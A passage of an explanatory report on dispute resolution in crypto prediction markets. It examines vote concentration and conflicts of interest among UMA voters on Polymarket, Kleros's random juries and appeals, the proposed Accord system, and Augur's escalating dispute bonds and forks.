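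The CFTC does not appear to have taken a public position on UMA's settlements. In 2022 it acted against Polymarket for running an unregistered market, not for settling bets unfairly. Polymarket moved its disputes to UMA the same year. As Chepkova explains, using outside voters helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the CFTC's reach. That argument weakens the more often Polymarket's own notes determine the result.

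Losers could also turn to federal prosecutors. The law firm Steptoe reports that Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, expects more prosecutions involving prediction markets. But a prosecutor would have to prove deceit, which takes more than an unclear rule.

Exchanges registered with the CFTC face more specific expectations. Under CFTC guidance quoted in *The Right to Ask a Question*, an exchange that relies on an outside party to calculate a settlement price should check that the party's practices minimise "the opportunity or incentive to manipulate" the result. Polymarket's separate American exchange is registered with the CFTC, and its own markets team decides outcomes, according to InGame's *Polymarket Review*. The guidance does not cover Polymarket's offshore markets, and it would be hard for UMA's vote to meet that standard as long as voters can bet on the markets they decide.

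## Who votes, and what they had at stake

UMA's voters can bet on the markets they decide, and some do. Most voters are anonymous, but the blockchain records their votes after the reveal, along with the trades that Polymarket settles there. Anyone can therefore count the tokens belonging to each wallet (a blockchain account) and look for wallets that both vote and trade.

### How concentrated the votes are

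Using a public dashboard of UMA voting, Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the thirteen largest more than 65%. Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* (2026), by Nicole and Pogkas, covered a longer period. According to Cross, it traced roughly half of all the UMA voted on Polymarket disputes over three years to nine wallets. The Wall Street Journal investigation by Osipovich and Kessler found that ten wallets cast the majority of votes in most individual disputes.

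Many more people vote, but with very little weight. At one point during a voting round, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, a live tracker, showed that 362 voters had committed 8.29 million UMA and that 22 of them had supplied 94.6% of it. Those 22 averaged about 356,000 tokens each, worth some $180,000 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents. The other 340 averaged about 1,300 tokens, worth less than $700. In another round that Betmoar tracked, 17 of 332 voters supplied 93.8% of the tokens.

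Large holders can block an answer more easily than they can impose one, because an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win. In Rahman and colleagues' data, everyone outside the top five had at most 54.4% of the votes, so no answer could win without at least one of the five. Rahman and colleagues say the thirteen largest wallets could pass an answer by themselves, but that depends on whether their 65% is a share of the stake or of the votes cast. If 16 million of 20 million staked tokens vote, 65% of the votes is 10.4 million, short of the 13 million required.

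Counting wallets is also an imperfect way to count decision-makers. One person can split a holding across several wallets, which makes the vote look less concentrated than it is. UMA.rocks, by contrast, pools tokens from many holders and lets a committee decide how to vote with them. Cross reports that its website advertised a 21.12% annual return to holders who delegated their votes. According to ReadOn, UMA.rocks accounts for around 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

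### Voters with positions in the market

Osipovich and Kessler also linked at least 60% of the voters active over the past year directly to Polymarket accounts, according to ReadOn's summary of their findings. In more than 300 disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Chepkova puts this at roughly one dispute in five.

The true numbers are probably higher, since a trader who votes from a separate wallet may escape detection. But neither figure measures influence. Having a Polymarket account creates no conflict unless the voter has bet on the disputed market, and the count of 300 includes both disputes in which only one tiny holder had a bet and disputes in which the largest holders did. If those 300 were one in five, there were about 1,500 disputes in all. With 350 voters in each dispute, and only one interested voter in each of the 300, fewer than one vote in 1,000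 would have come from someone with a bet. But if the interested voters included several of the ten largest wallets, they could have decided many of those 300 disputes.

A UMA.rocks committee member known as Scout told the Wall Street Journal that he regularly voted on contracts while holding positions in them. UMA.rocks removed him after others accused him of manipulation, which he denied. The professional trader Domer had complained in April 2026 that the committee's decisions came from people with money in the markets they were resolving.

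In July 2025, four unnamed traders told DL News, in *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore*, that a group of wealthy bettors coordinated through a private Discord channel of about 50 members. When a proposed outcome went against them, members allegedly challenged it and then flooded UMA's discussions with arguments for their side, using several accounts to fake a consensus. One source said they did this just before the vote so that opponents would reply too late.

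DL News could not confirm that the channel served this purpose, but it found that prominent members' wallets had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. One of these members, Abhishek Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied any coordination and called the idea an "urban legend". His record is weak evidence against him, because the accusers had picked out traders already known for winning, and a trader who reads rules unusually well would also win disputes.

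The chat logs that DL News saw are more direct evidence. In one, an UMA holder said that prominent Polymarket bettors frequently asked for votes in line with their bets. Kylasa and another accused trader, known as 50-Pence, denied sending such messages. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said his team knew of no such approaches.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

50-Pence also started the best-known dispute over UMA's voters. In early 2025 the United States was negotiating for access to Ukraine's minerals, and traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. Struct records the rules of a closely related market, which counted the announcement of a deal "regardless of if/when the deal is enacted" and relied on official information from the two governments.

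In late March, 50-Pence proposed Yes. He later told DL News that the US Treasury Secretary had said on television, "we have a deal tomorrow". He thought the announcement still counted after the deal fell apart. He was right that, under the related market's rules, an announced deal did not have to take effect. But the Secretary was talking about a deal he expected the next day, and an American official cannot agree to anything on Ukraine's behalf. Liu and colleagues treat the case as a clear settlement failure because public evidence showed that there was no qualifying agreement and that the market was not ready to resolve.

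The proposer seems to have had a large stake in the result. A pseudonymous investigator, Mr Ozi, found that the proposing wallet had bet $200,000 on Yes. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told DL News that the proposal was deliberately timed for a weekend, when fewer people were watching. After another trader challenged the proposal, many people posted in the market's evidence thread on Discord, urging UMA's voters to choose Yes.

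The vote ended in Yes, and suspicion fell on one large holder. According to ForkLog, the journalist Colin Wu wrote that this holder had cast 5 million UMA through three accounts, or 25% of the votes. Other coverage focused on a single wallet, BornTooLate.eth. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* put its holding at about 1.3 million UMA, which would be only 6.5% of the votes if Wu's figures are right. The wallet may have been one of the three accounts, but its holding alone would not account for 25% of the votes.

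Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, states that the holder of this quarter of the votes changed the outcome. An answer needed only a simple majority at the time, so the holder also needed a third of the remaining votes on the same side. The holder was decisive if Yes won with less than 75% of all votes, since above that level Yes would have won even if the holder had voted against it. This calculation leaves out any influence on voters who saw which way the holder was leaning.

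Polymarket had posted a clarification that it was too early to resolve the market because the two countries had not reached an agreement. After the vote, the company admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. It called the situation unprecedented and promised to work with UMA to prevent another, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". It also defended UMA's voting process, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). These statements are consistent only if "market failure" means that the contracts failed to pay out as the oracle instructed. The contracts did pay out as instructed, so holders of No received nothing.

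An X user quoted in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* blamed negligence by Polymarket and UMA rather than an attack. In this account, Polymarket posted its clarification only after everyone had committed their votes. Voters could then only reveal or withhold them, and withholding would have cost the owner of 5 million UMA about $7,700 in slashing. The large holders revealed their votes for Yes and avoided the penalty, although they could have pushed the question into another round if enough of them had withheld their votes.

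If this timing is right, the voters had not yet seen Polymarket's note when they chose Yes, so they were not defying it. The blockchain's timestamps could confirm or refute the timing. But the account does not explain why people who had followed the news chose Yes, since the lack of an agreement was already public.

Polymarket's next market on the subject, which drew $11 million in trading, fixed one gap in the wording. According to Struct, it required the two countries to "enact or sign" a deal between March 31 and April 30, so a television interview would no longer count as an agreement.

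### The case for letting traders vote

Lambur argues that UMA is designed to guard against dishonesty. Voters know they are entering "a den of snakes", he told DL News, and the game encourages them to vote for what they believe. Slashing and the secret ballot make it risky to vote for a bad answer just to rescue a bet. Journalists could investigate the votes only because they become public afterwards. Lambur also said that UMA is suspicious of people with large positions in ambiguous markets.

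The penalty does little to deter dishonest voting, since a voter with 10,000 UMA and $1,000 bet on the market would hardly worry about losing $5. But that voter also has only 0.05% of a 20 million UMA stake, so their vote will almost never change whether the bet pays, and voting dishonestly would gain them next to nothing. Because most UMA voters have so little weight, most of their conflicts of interest may be too small to matter.

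This reasoning does not cover large holders or persuasion. A holder with 1.3 million UMA can tip a close vote and may gain far more from a bet than the 1,300 UMA at risk from slashing. A trader with no tokens can sway voters who hold millions by posting on Discord, as 50-Pence's supporters allegedly tried to do.

Scout argued that conflicts of interest improve the verdicts. ReadOn quotes him as saying that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research, whereas traders have a reason to find the right answer. He told the Wall Street Journal that the choice was between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest".

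UMA pays a small token holder less for a correct vote than their time is worth, even if checking the answer takes only five minutes, while someone with $5,000 in a market may spend hours on the rules and the sources. But a trader who has already bought Yes has more reason to look for evidence that supports Yes than for evidence against it, so the research makes them better informed but not impartial.

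Courts deal with this by letting interested parties present evidence and having someone else decide. Traders can already present their findings in UMA's Discord channels, so voters could use Scout's research without giving him a vote, though they would still have to take the time to read it.

Polymarket also points out that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. That limits how many traders a biased vote could hurt, but disputed markets are much larger than average, and the traders in them have no other judge.

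### Telling bias from belief

People usually bet on what they think will happen. A voter who reads a rule, concludes that the answer is Yes, buys Yes and then votes Yes has acted consistently and perhaps honestly, but the record of their bet and vote would look the same if they had voted Yes only to protect the bet.

Suppose that sincere voters vote with their bets 95% of the time and biased voters always do. A vote that matches a bet is then very weak evidence of bias. It is much stronger evidence if the facts turned against the bet after the voter placed it, because perhaps only 20% of sincere voters would still vote with their bets.

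| Situation | Sincere voters who vote with their bet | Biased voters who do | A match multiplies the odds of bias by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Evidence turned against the bet | 20% | 100% | 5 |

These percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones from public data. They could use the timing of each purchase to work out which situation a voter was in. In the Strategy market, for example, a voter who bought No in early May had not yet heard of any sale, and the company's filing on June 1 gave them a reason to reconsider. Someone who bought No after Polymarket's note may simply have predicted the verdict. It would be more damaging to find that a large holder had bought nearly worthless shares after the outcome was clear, then voted to make them pay out.

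In the mineral deal market, if the proposing wallet put $200,000 into Yes and held its shares to the end, it must have paid an average of at least 78 cents a share, because no trader made more than about $55,000. It would then have bought mostly when other traders already thought Yes likely, which does not look like a plan to buy worthless shares and force through a false result. The proposal could still have been an attempt to secure a profit that was disappearing as the talks stalled.

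Polymarket's series of contracts with different deadlines would allow a cleaner test of whether voters are sincere. The rules are nearly identical, but the same voter may hold Yes on one date and No on another. If a voter accepted a vague announcement as a signed peace deal in the June 15 Iran contract, where they held Yes, but demanded a signature in another contract, where they held No, their reading of the rules could not easily explain both votes. A voter who repeatedly votes against their own positions is probably sincere, unless they have larger bets in other wallets.

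Even proven bias would matter to traders only if it changed results. Researchers could recount each dispute without the voters who had a stake in the outcome, then again with those votes switched to the other side. If neither recount changes the result, it did not depend on those votes. Close votes would be the most informative, but they are rare. DL News found that in 26 of the 30 most recent disputes, at least 95% of the votes went to the winning answer.

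These lopsided results also explain much of Bloomberg's finding, as Cross quotes it, that the nine wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". If 95% of all votes go to the winner and nine wallets cast half of the total, at least 90% of their tokens must have backed the winner, even if they cast every losing vote. Any group with that share of the votes would appear to vote together and win, whether or not its members had ever communicated.

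By the same arithmetic, when 95% of all votes went to the winner, at least 90% of the votes from outside the group did too. So the nine did not overrule the other voters in such disputes. They may still have influenced them, if the others guessed how the nine would vote and followed to avoid a penalty. Or everyone may have followed the same signals, such as a clarification from Polymarket. In some disputes, including many over premature proposals, the answer was obvious.

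To tell these apart, researchers would need to know who spoke first. They could compare when people made public statements on Discord with when wallets committed their votes, and check whether prices moved after a large holder announced a choice. They could also check whether the nine stayed together in the four of 30 disputes that were less one-sided, since independent judges should sometimes split on a hard question. Tracing where the wallets got their tokens might give a simpler answer, if it showed that several had the same owner.

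There is some direct evidence that voters follow others against their own judgment. DL News saw a conversation in which an UMA holder admitted voting against their own view of how a market should have resolved. Several other people told the reporters that the penalty encourages this. One admission cannot show how common the behavior is, but it does mean that a 95% majority may include people who think the answer is wrong.

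### Attempts to change the vote

UMA could require voters to recuse themselves from markets in which they hold positions. Under the present rules, recusal would often prevent a decision. If holders of 20% of the stake stepped aside, an answer would need 81% of the remaining stake, and if holders of more than 35% did so, no answer could win. UMA would therefore have to leave recused voters out of the count and waive the tokens they would otherwise lose for not voting.

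Enforcement would be harder. Osipovich and Kessler could link so many voters to trading accounts partly because those voters had little reason to hide the link. A ban would give them a reason, and a new wallet costs almost nothing, so the voters most willing to break the rule would be the hardest to catch.

Voters could evade disclosure in the same way, but disclosure would not interfere with the threshold. UMA could publish each linked wallet's positions next to its vote, using the public records the journalists used. Honest voters would lose some privacy, but traders could see at once whether a result depended on people who stood to gain from it.

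The higher threshold that UMA adopted in May 2025 makes the mineral deal vote harder to repeat. Someone with a quarter of the stake now needs the support of more than half of the remaining stake, instead of a third of the remaining votes. But the change also gave large holders the power to block answers, as described above, and the token's falling price has made a large stake cheaper to buy. Five million UMA would have cost about $7.7 million in March 2025 and about $2.6 million at the May 2026 price. Rahman and colleagues warn of a possible spiral in which successful attacks lower the token's price and make further attacks cheaper.

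Other proposals would take the decision away from the full body of token holders. In Accord, an arbitration system for the Solana blockchain, a larger stake improves a juror's chances of selection, but every selected juror has an equal vote. Schuh contrasts this with UMA, where a large holder can use their full voting weight in every dispute. Under random selection, a trader with a bet on the outcome could not count on becoming a juror.

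The trading platform Hyperliquid has removed the token vote. Since May 2026, the operators of its blockchain have settled markets with automated news software and a data source chosen in advance, according to The Defiant. This method works for a price or a score, but no data feed could have settled the dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelensky was wearing a suit.

The investor Nic Carter thinks Polymarket should decide disputes itself instead of leaving them to "mysterious, anonymous token holders" (quoted in Chepkova). Traders would then know whom to hold responsible, but they would depend entirely on a company whose clarifications have already led to one lawsuit.

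Polymarket and Risk Labs confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace the UMA process, and they worked on an update with Eigen Labs, a blockchain developer. By June 2026 the project was "on pause". Eigen Labs founder Sreeram Kannan told Bloomberg that Polymarket had been focusing on expansion and that his company had not worked on the update for several months. Polymarket chief executive Shayne Coplan had called the process "messy" in March and promised unspecified improvements. Polymarket has since introduced new contracts, but in December 2026 UMA's token holders still had to decide whether Satoshi's bitcoin had moved.

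## Kleros: jurors drawn by lot

Kleros gives each dispute to a small panel that a program draws at random from volunteer jurors. It has operated on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018 and takes many kinds of dispute, including some from prediction markets. The parties' fees pay the jurors, and a party who dislikes the verdict can pay for a larger panel. At UMA, by contrast, every token holder may vote on every dispute, and losing traders cannot appeal.

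### From stake to verdict

*Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) illustrates the process with Alice, an entrepreneur in France who hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website. A blockchain program holds Alice's payment and names Kleros as the arbitrator. It also specifies a court, the number of jurors and the possible verdicts, such as refunding Alice or paying Bob. Bob delivers a site that Alice thinks is poor, and she opens a dispute.

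Kleros arranges its specialised courts in a tree, with a General Court at the top. People who want to judge website disputes stake PNK, Kleros's token, in the court for that subject, which also makes them available to the courts above it. They can't stake the same tokens in every branch, so they have a reason to choose the subjects they know best.

The program selects jurors by drawing staked tokens at random. In one example, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the program draws five. One person owns two of the five, so gets two votes. Large holders are more likely to serve, but nobody gains by splitting tokens among several accounts.

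Both sides submit evidence and arguments. Each court has a written policy on how jurors should reason from the evidence, much like a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors commit to secret votes and reveal them later, as UMA's voters do, and the option with the most votes wins.

Jurors who chose the winning option share the fees and the deposits that the others lose. The deposit for each vote is a fixed percentage of the court's minimum stake. If the minimum is 2,000 PNK and the percentage is 10%, a juror with one vote risks 200 PNK, however much they have staked.

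A court must set the fee and the deposit so that reading the evidence pays and guessing does not. Let f be the fee per juror, D the deposit and e the cost of reading the case. A careful juror votes for the winning option with probability p, and a guesser does so with probability t. Let S be the chance that at least one juror on the panel chooses the winning option. If the other jurors are careful, Lesaege and colleagues require

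S × (f + D) − D − e > 0 > (t/p) × S × (f + D) − D

where the left side is a careful juror's expected gain and the right side is a guesser's. Take a panel of three with a $10 fee, a $20 deposit and $5 of effort, and suppose careful jurors pick the winner 80% of the time and guessers 50%. A careful juror then gains $4.76 on average and a guesser loses $1.40. If the deposit were only $10, the guesser would gain $2.40. The formula depends on how often jurors pick the winning option, which need not be the right one.

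### Four appeals

Each appeal needs twice as many jurors as the previous round, plus one. The appealing party must cover the jurors' fees, which equal the fee per juror times the number of jurors. The table assumes a fee of $10 per juror. Its last column gives the chance that someone with a quarter of the stake would draw a majority of the votes if the case stayed in the same court.

| Round | Jurors | Fees | Total so far | Chance of a majority with 25% of the stake |
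|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 3 | $30 | $30 | 15.6% |
| First appeal | 7 | $70 | $100 | 7.1% |
| Second appeal | 15 | $150 | $250 | 1.7% |
| Third appeal | 31 | $310 | $560 | 0.1% |
| Fourth appeal | 63 | $630 | $1,190 | 0.001% |

A holder with a quarter of the stake always has a quarter of the votes in UMA, but may have none or all of the votes on a Kleros panel because jurors are drawn by lot. A large panel makes it very unlikely that this holder will control the verdict. If someone holds more than half the stake, however, a larger panel makes their control more likely.

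An appeal can also move the case to a court higher in the tree once the panel reaches a set size. More people have staked there, but they may know less about the subject. Under the General Court's policy, jurors who lack the necessary skills, such as knowledge of Korean in a translation dispute, should therefore uphold the earlier verdict unless they see signs of bribery or another attack.

Under one of Kleros's funding arrangements, both sides must deposit money for an appeal, and a side that doesn't pay loses by default. To protect people who can't afford the deposit, Kleros lets outsiders pay it for them. If the side they funded wins, the outsiders receive a share of an extra deposit from the other side.

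The final verdict determines which jurors from every round earn money. Suppose two jurors on the first panel side with Alice and one with Bob, and Bob wins on appeal. With the $10 fees and $20 deposits above, the juror who sided with Bob collects all $30 in fees and the other two jurors' deposits, which total $40. In UMA, a voter in the minority can't be rewarded through a later appeal.

### A record without an error rate

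Kleros reports that it has decided more than a thousand cases and has over 760 active jurors in 23 courts. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023), in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, report more than 1,500 disputes, mainly over curated lists, escrow payments, insurance and exchange token listings. Kleros (2025) reports that a new version of the court had reached 100 cases in its test phase by September 2025.

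Kleros's summary of its record omits how often jurors agree, how often losers appeal, and how much of the stake the largest jurors hold. Researchers could calculate all three from the blockchain. But even a high rate of agreement would not show that the verdicts were right, since jurors earn money by agreeing.

No study appears to have measured Kleros's error rate. Someone could estimate it by asking experienced arbitrators to decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the verdicts.

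Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, shows why an arbitrator's error rate matters. He designed a sales contract in which a buyer and seller who disagree each bet that an arbitrator will find them honest. If the bet equals the price and the arbitrator errs less than half the time, honesty is the best strategy for both. For a $100 sale, honesty is worth at least $60 more than cheating if the error rate is 20%, and at least $20 more if it is 40%.

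### A cat in the snow and other contested words

Kleros began in 2018 with a pilot called Doges on Trial. People submitted pictures of "doges", the dogs of an internet meme, to a list, and anyone could challenge a picture before Kleros jurors. To test the system, Kleros offered 50 ETH to anyone who got a cat onto the list. Someone called Ricky submitted a picture of an animal in the snow, taken from an angle, and nobody challenged it within 24 hours. He then claimed the reward, using other photographs of the animal to show that it was a cat.

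Coopérative Kleros, the French organisation behind the system, refused to pay. Under its rules, a picture "must clearly display a doge or a cat", and hidden animals that a normal observer could not see without help did not count. The cooperative argued that this picture did not make clear which animal it showed. Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the jurors ruled for the cooperative.

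LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* argues that the verdict was wrong. The animal was plainly visible, and the rules' only example of a hidden animal was one a few pixels wide. The purpose of the rules also favoured Ricky, because the pilot was meant to test whether other people could tell cats from dogs. A reader replied that "clearly display a doge or a cat" could also mean that viewers must be able to tell which it is, but still thought Ricky had the better case.

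The principle of reading ambiguous wording against its drafter also favours Ricky, since the cooperative had written the rules and would have to pay. The jurors had a possible conflict of interest, because they held Kleros's token and a loss of 50 ETH would have hurt the project.

Jurors seem to have followed the purpose of a rule more closely in a case about Grid+, a token whose backers wanted the Ethfinex exchange to list it. The rules required a third-party audit. ConsenSys Diligence had done the audit, but Grid+ had started in ConsenSys's incubator. According to Kleros, the jurors rejected the token even though the project seemed legitimate.

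Proof of Humanity, a register meant to list each person only once, required a "front-facing picture". Kevin Owocki, the founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, submitted one in which he looked away from the camera at an angle. People argued at length over what angle was acceptable, and someone filmed an hour-long street poll about it. The jurors rejected his profile, but he could submit a better photograph, while a trader who loses a disputed market has no similar way to fix the result.

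More money depended on the wording of insurance policies in May 2022, when UST, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at $1, collapsed. Unslashed Finance had sold cover against this, and anyone who thought a claim broke the terms could challenge it before Kleros. CryptoSlate's *Insurance protocols are paying out millions to UST holders* reported that, early in the collapse, Unslashed told customers not to sell their UST because the conditions for a claim were not yet met. Kleros' *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter in the History of Insurance* reports that UST accounted for 82 of the 84 claims Unslashed had ever received. It names three that went to jurors but does not give the verdicts.

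### Disputes from the Omen prediction market

Kleros also served as the final arbitrator for Omen, a prediction market that the blockchain company Gnosis built. Disputes reached Kleros through Realitio, a service for settling questions, according to Kleros' *A Good Omen*.

One dispute concerned an Omen market on whether there would be a day with at least 1,000 "reported Corona death in the US" in the first 14 days of July 2020. Sources gave contradictory daily figures, and the question did not specify which one to use. The jurors chose Yes. Another dispute, in December 2020, concerned whether Joe Biden would win the presidential election. One side argued that nobody could know the final result yet, which on Polymarket would have been an argument for "too early". The jurors again chose Yes. Kleros reports payouts of more than $2.5 million in each case.

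Omen's traders also faced the problem that judges could have bets on the outcome. A document supporting Yes in the coronavirus case, case302 (2020), repeated an allegation that a user who had posted a bond of 42 ETH on No had also opened a market on the Kleros verdict. Such a market would have let jurors bet on their own decision. The allegation came from one side of the dispute and does not show that any juror placed such a bet.

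Prediction-market disputes went to the General Court, the final court of appeal for every other court. A proposal on Goverland, a site for governance votes, would send them to a specialised Oracle Court instead and leave the General Court free for appeals.

### Whether jurors judge or guess

Kleros jurors earn money by matching the final verdict, so critics argue that Kleros pays them to predict other jurors rather than to judge. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) makes this case against both Kleros and UMA. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually settle to save the fees, so many cases that reach jurors have no Schelling point. Jurors may instead converge on a shared prejudice or mistake, which Hochgürtel calls a "phony" focal point.

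The criticism matters legally because courts in more than 170 jurisdictions enforce arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Kleros maintains that its process can be legally binding. Hochgürtel argues that Kleros verdicts are not awards even when they are correct, because arbitrators must look for the best-justified answer and test it through discussion or written reasons. If courts agree, winners may be able to collect only the money a blockchain program already holds.

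Lesaege and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that jurors will find some options more likely than others even when no answer is obvious, and that no court is always right. But the option jurors find most likely may not be the fairest.

Court policies are a better reply, because they give jurors who must predict how strangers will vote a shared text to start from. In the Grid+ case, the audit rule gave every juror the same question. But a shared text helps less when it has two reasonable readings, as in the cat case.

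Appeals also give jurors a reason to look for good arguments. Nobody knows in advance who will hear an appeal, and the new jurors can read the earlier jurors' explanations, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*. An outvoted juror with a convincing argument may persuade the next panel and collect the fees. This works only if someone is likely to appeal. Lesaege and colleagues admit that a program can't easily distinguish a real explanation from random text, and they propose a separate court to penalise jurors who break the policy.

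A little evidence suggests that jurors consider the merits. In the cat case, a juror who voted for the cooperative wrote that nothing was hidden but it was impossible to tell a dog from a cat. A juror who voted for Ricky called the picture "fair game". Neither mentioned what other jurors might think, though a juror who had voted by guessing the others' views would be unlikely to admit it.

Jurors in the pilot also seemed to respond to evidence. Some people submitted portraits of doges, the former rulers of Venice. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, Paolo Lucio Anafesto did worse than Leonardo Loredan, perhaps because the evidence described Anafesto only as "believed to be" a doge. Historians are unsure whether he existed.

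In *Decentralised Justice*, Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) defend Kleros as a complement to courts, not a replacement. This is easier to accept for a dispute over a $200 website, where the parties could hardly afford a lawyer, than for one over a market worth millions.

### One vote per juror in Accord

Accord, the arbitration system that Schuh proposed for the Solana blockchain in October 2026, keeps Kleros's basic payments and expanding panels but gives each juror only one vote. If the program draws an account that already has a seat on the panel, it draws again.

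| | Kleros | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per juror | One for each time the program draws their tokens | One |
| Courts | A tree under the General Court | Independent courts that anyone can create |
| Tokens | PNK for stakes | Each court chooses one token for stakes and another for fees |
| Appeals | Up the tree to the General Court | At most three, ending with 31 jurors |
| If someone buys most of the stake | Users can split the token into two versions | No remedy, but other courts can use different tokens |

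Large holders can weaken the one-vote rule by dividing their tokens among many accounts. Someone with a quarter of the stake could never take two of three seats with one account, but would regain most of the chance of doing so with many. Accord lets a court require a credential, such as a professional licence or proof that an account belongs to a unique person, which makes extra accounts harder to obtain. Lesaege and colleagues planned a similar option in 2021, using the Proof of Humanity register.

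Accord also rewards people whose appeals succeed, but the reward grows much more slowly than the cost of appealing. At the third appeal, the reward is four times the fee for one juror, while the person appealing must put up 63 times that fee, about half of it as a refundable bond.

Larger panels improve verdicts only if jurors are better than chance. Schuh calculates that if each juror is right 55% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of 31 is right 71% of the time. If jurors are right less than half the time, larger panels do worse. Jurors who share a misreading of a rule do not make independent mistakes, so adding more of them may not help.

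Schuh has tested these ideas with formulas and simulations, not with data from real disputes. He warns that a court should accept only disputes worth less than the cost of corrupting the court. An attacker who had to bribe a majority in all four rounds would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 jurors, or 30 in total. In his example, each juror earns a $5 fee and risks 200 units of the staking token. If each unit is worth $1, the bribes would cost at least $6,150. To protect a dispute worth $1 million, the fee and deposit together would have to exceed $33,000 per juror.

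## Augur: rising bonds and the Invalid outcome

Augur, a prediction market that opened on Ethereum in July 2018, requires each new challenger to post a larger bond, whereas Kleros responds to an appeal with a larger panel. Anyone could write an Augur market, and nobody had the power to reject or correct the text. The white paper *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015; later revised) describes how holders of the platform's token, REP, were to judge the results.

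### From first report to fork

A market's creator names a reporter and a source for the outcome, which can be as vague as "common knowledge". After the event, the reporter has three days to stake REP on an outcome. If the reporter misses that deadline, anyone can report, and the first person to do so receives a bond that the creator posted if the report proves correct.

REP holders then have seven days to dispute the report. To overturn it, they must jointly stake a bond on another outcome:

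B = 2A − 3S

where A is all the REP staked on the market so far and S is the part already on the outcome they favour. Suppose the reporter stakes 100 REP on No, and two groups then keep overturning each other.

| Step | New stake | Total on No | Total on Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report: No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| First dispute: Yes | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Second dispute: No | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Third dispute: Yes | 600 | 400 | 800 |
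| Fourth dispute: No | 1,200 | 1,600 | 800 |

After each successful dispute, the leading answer has twice as much stake as the other. If a week passes without another dispute, that answer becomes final and its backers share the losing stake, which gives them a 50% return. People who backed the losing answer lose their whole stake, whereas a UMA voter in the same position loses 0.1%.

Because the bonds keep doubling, the dispute soon becomes too expensive for most people. Once a bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens, Augur forks. In this example, the twelfth dispute would cause a fork. Peterson and colleagues proved that every market settles or forks after at most 20 rounds.

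A fork splits Augur into separate copies called universes, one for each possible answer. REP holders have 60 days to move their tokens into one universe, and they cannot move the tokens back. The universe that receives the most REP determines how the disputed market pays out.

### Why the threat should keep reporters honest

REP has value because its holders can earn a share of Augur's fees by reporting. Like Buterin, Peterson and colleagues rely on users to abandon the false copy after a fork. REP on that copy would then earn no fees and become worthless, so attackers could win the count and still lose the value of their tokens. If REP holders expect a fork to end this way, they can safely dispute a false report for the 50% return, and the report should be overturned long before a fork is needed.

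An attack could still be profitable if Augur's markets held enough money. Suppose they hold $10 million, and outside markets that copy Augur's results hold another $5 million. An attacker who controlled the outcome could gain at most $15 million. To win the fork, the attacker must move more REP to the false universe than honest holders move to the true one. Peterson and colleagues assume that at least 20% of all REP goes to the true universe. To make an attack unprofitable, 20% of the supply must therefore be worth more than $15 million, and the whole supply more than $75 million, or 7.5 times the amount in Augur's own markets. If more than half of all REP goes to the true universe, an attack cannot succeed at any price.

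The calculation also assumes that REP in the losing universe becomes worthless, but Peterson and colleagues give an example in which it might not. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on July 5, but TradeSports decided that the conditions had not been met because the US Department of Defense had not confirmed it, as the rules required. On Augur, some REP holders might have followed the rules and others the evident purpose of the bet, and each group could have kept trading in its own universe. If tokens in the attacker's universe kept half their value, the attack would cost half as much, and the whole supply of REP would have to be worth $150 million instead of $75 million.

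Forks also harm people outside the dispute. No other market can settle for up to 60 days, although trading can continue. REP holders must choose one universe and may lose everything if they choose badly, whereas owners of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin have coins on both sides after a split. Augur pays a 5% bonus to those who move in time. In the second version, tokens left behind after 60 days are stuck permanently, so crystalballbe, a community guide, advises holders to check for a fork at least once a month.

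### Paying both sides when the question fails

Augur's reporters were supposed to choose Invalid if a question was ambiguous or subjective, or if nobody knew the outcome by the market's end time. In the first version, every share in an Invalid market paid the same amount, which was 50 cents on the dollar in a yes/no market and about 33 cents in a market with three outcomes. UMA's 50-50 answer has the same effect.

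Refunds would have been fairer, but Augur's program could not calculate how much to repay each holder because traders could exchange shares without using Augur, as crystalballbe's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Researchers at the exchange Binance suggested in 2019 that Augur could trace the original purchases on the blockchain and repay buyers who still held their shares.

Paying Yes and No shares equally in an Invalid market gave people a reason to write bad questions. Suppose an author hides a flaw in a market where Yes is very unlikely, so Yes trades at 5 cents and No at 95. The author buys 10,000 Yes shares for $500. When reporters find the flaw and rule the market Invalid, those shares pay $5,000. The people who bought the matching No shares for $9,500 also get $5,000, so they lose $4,500 to the author even though they were right about the event.

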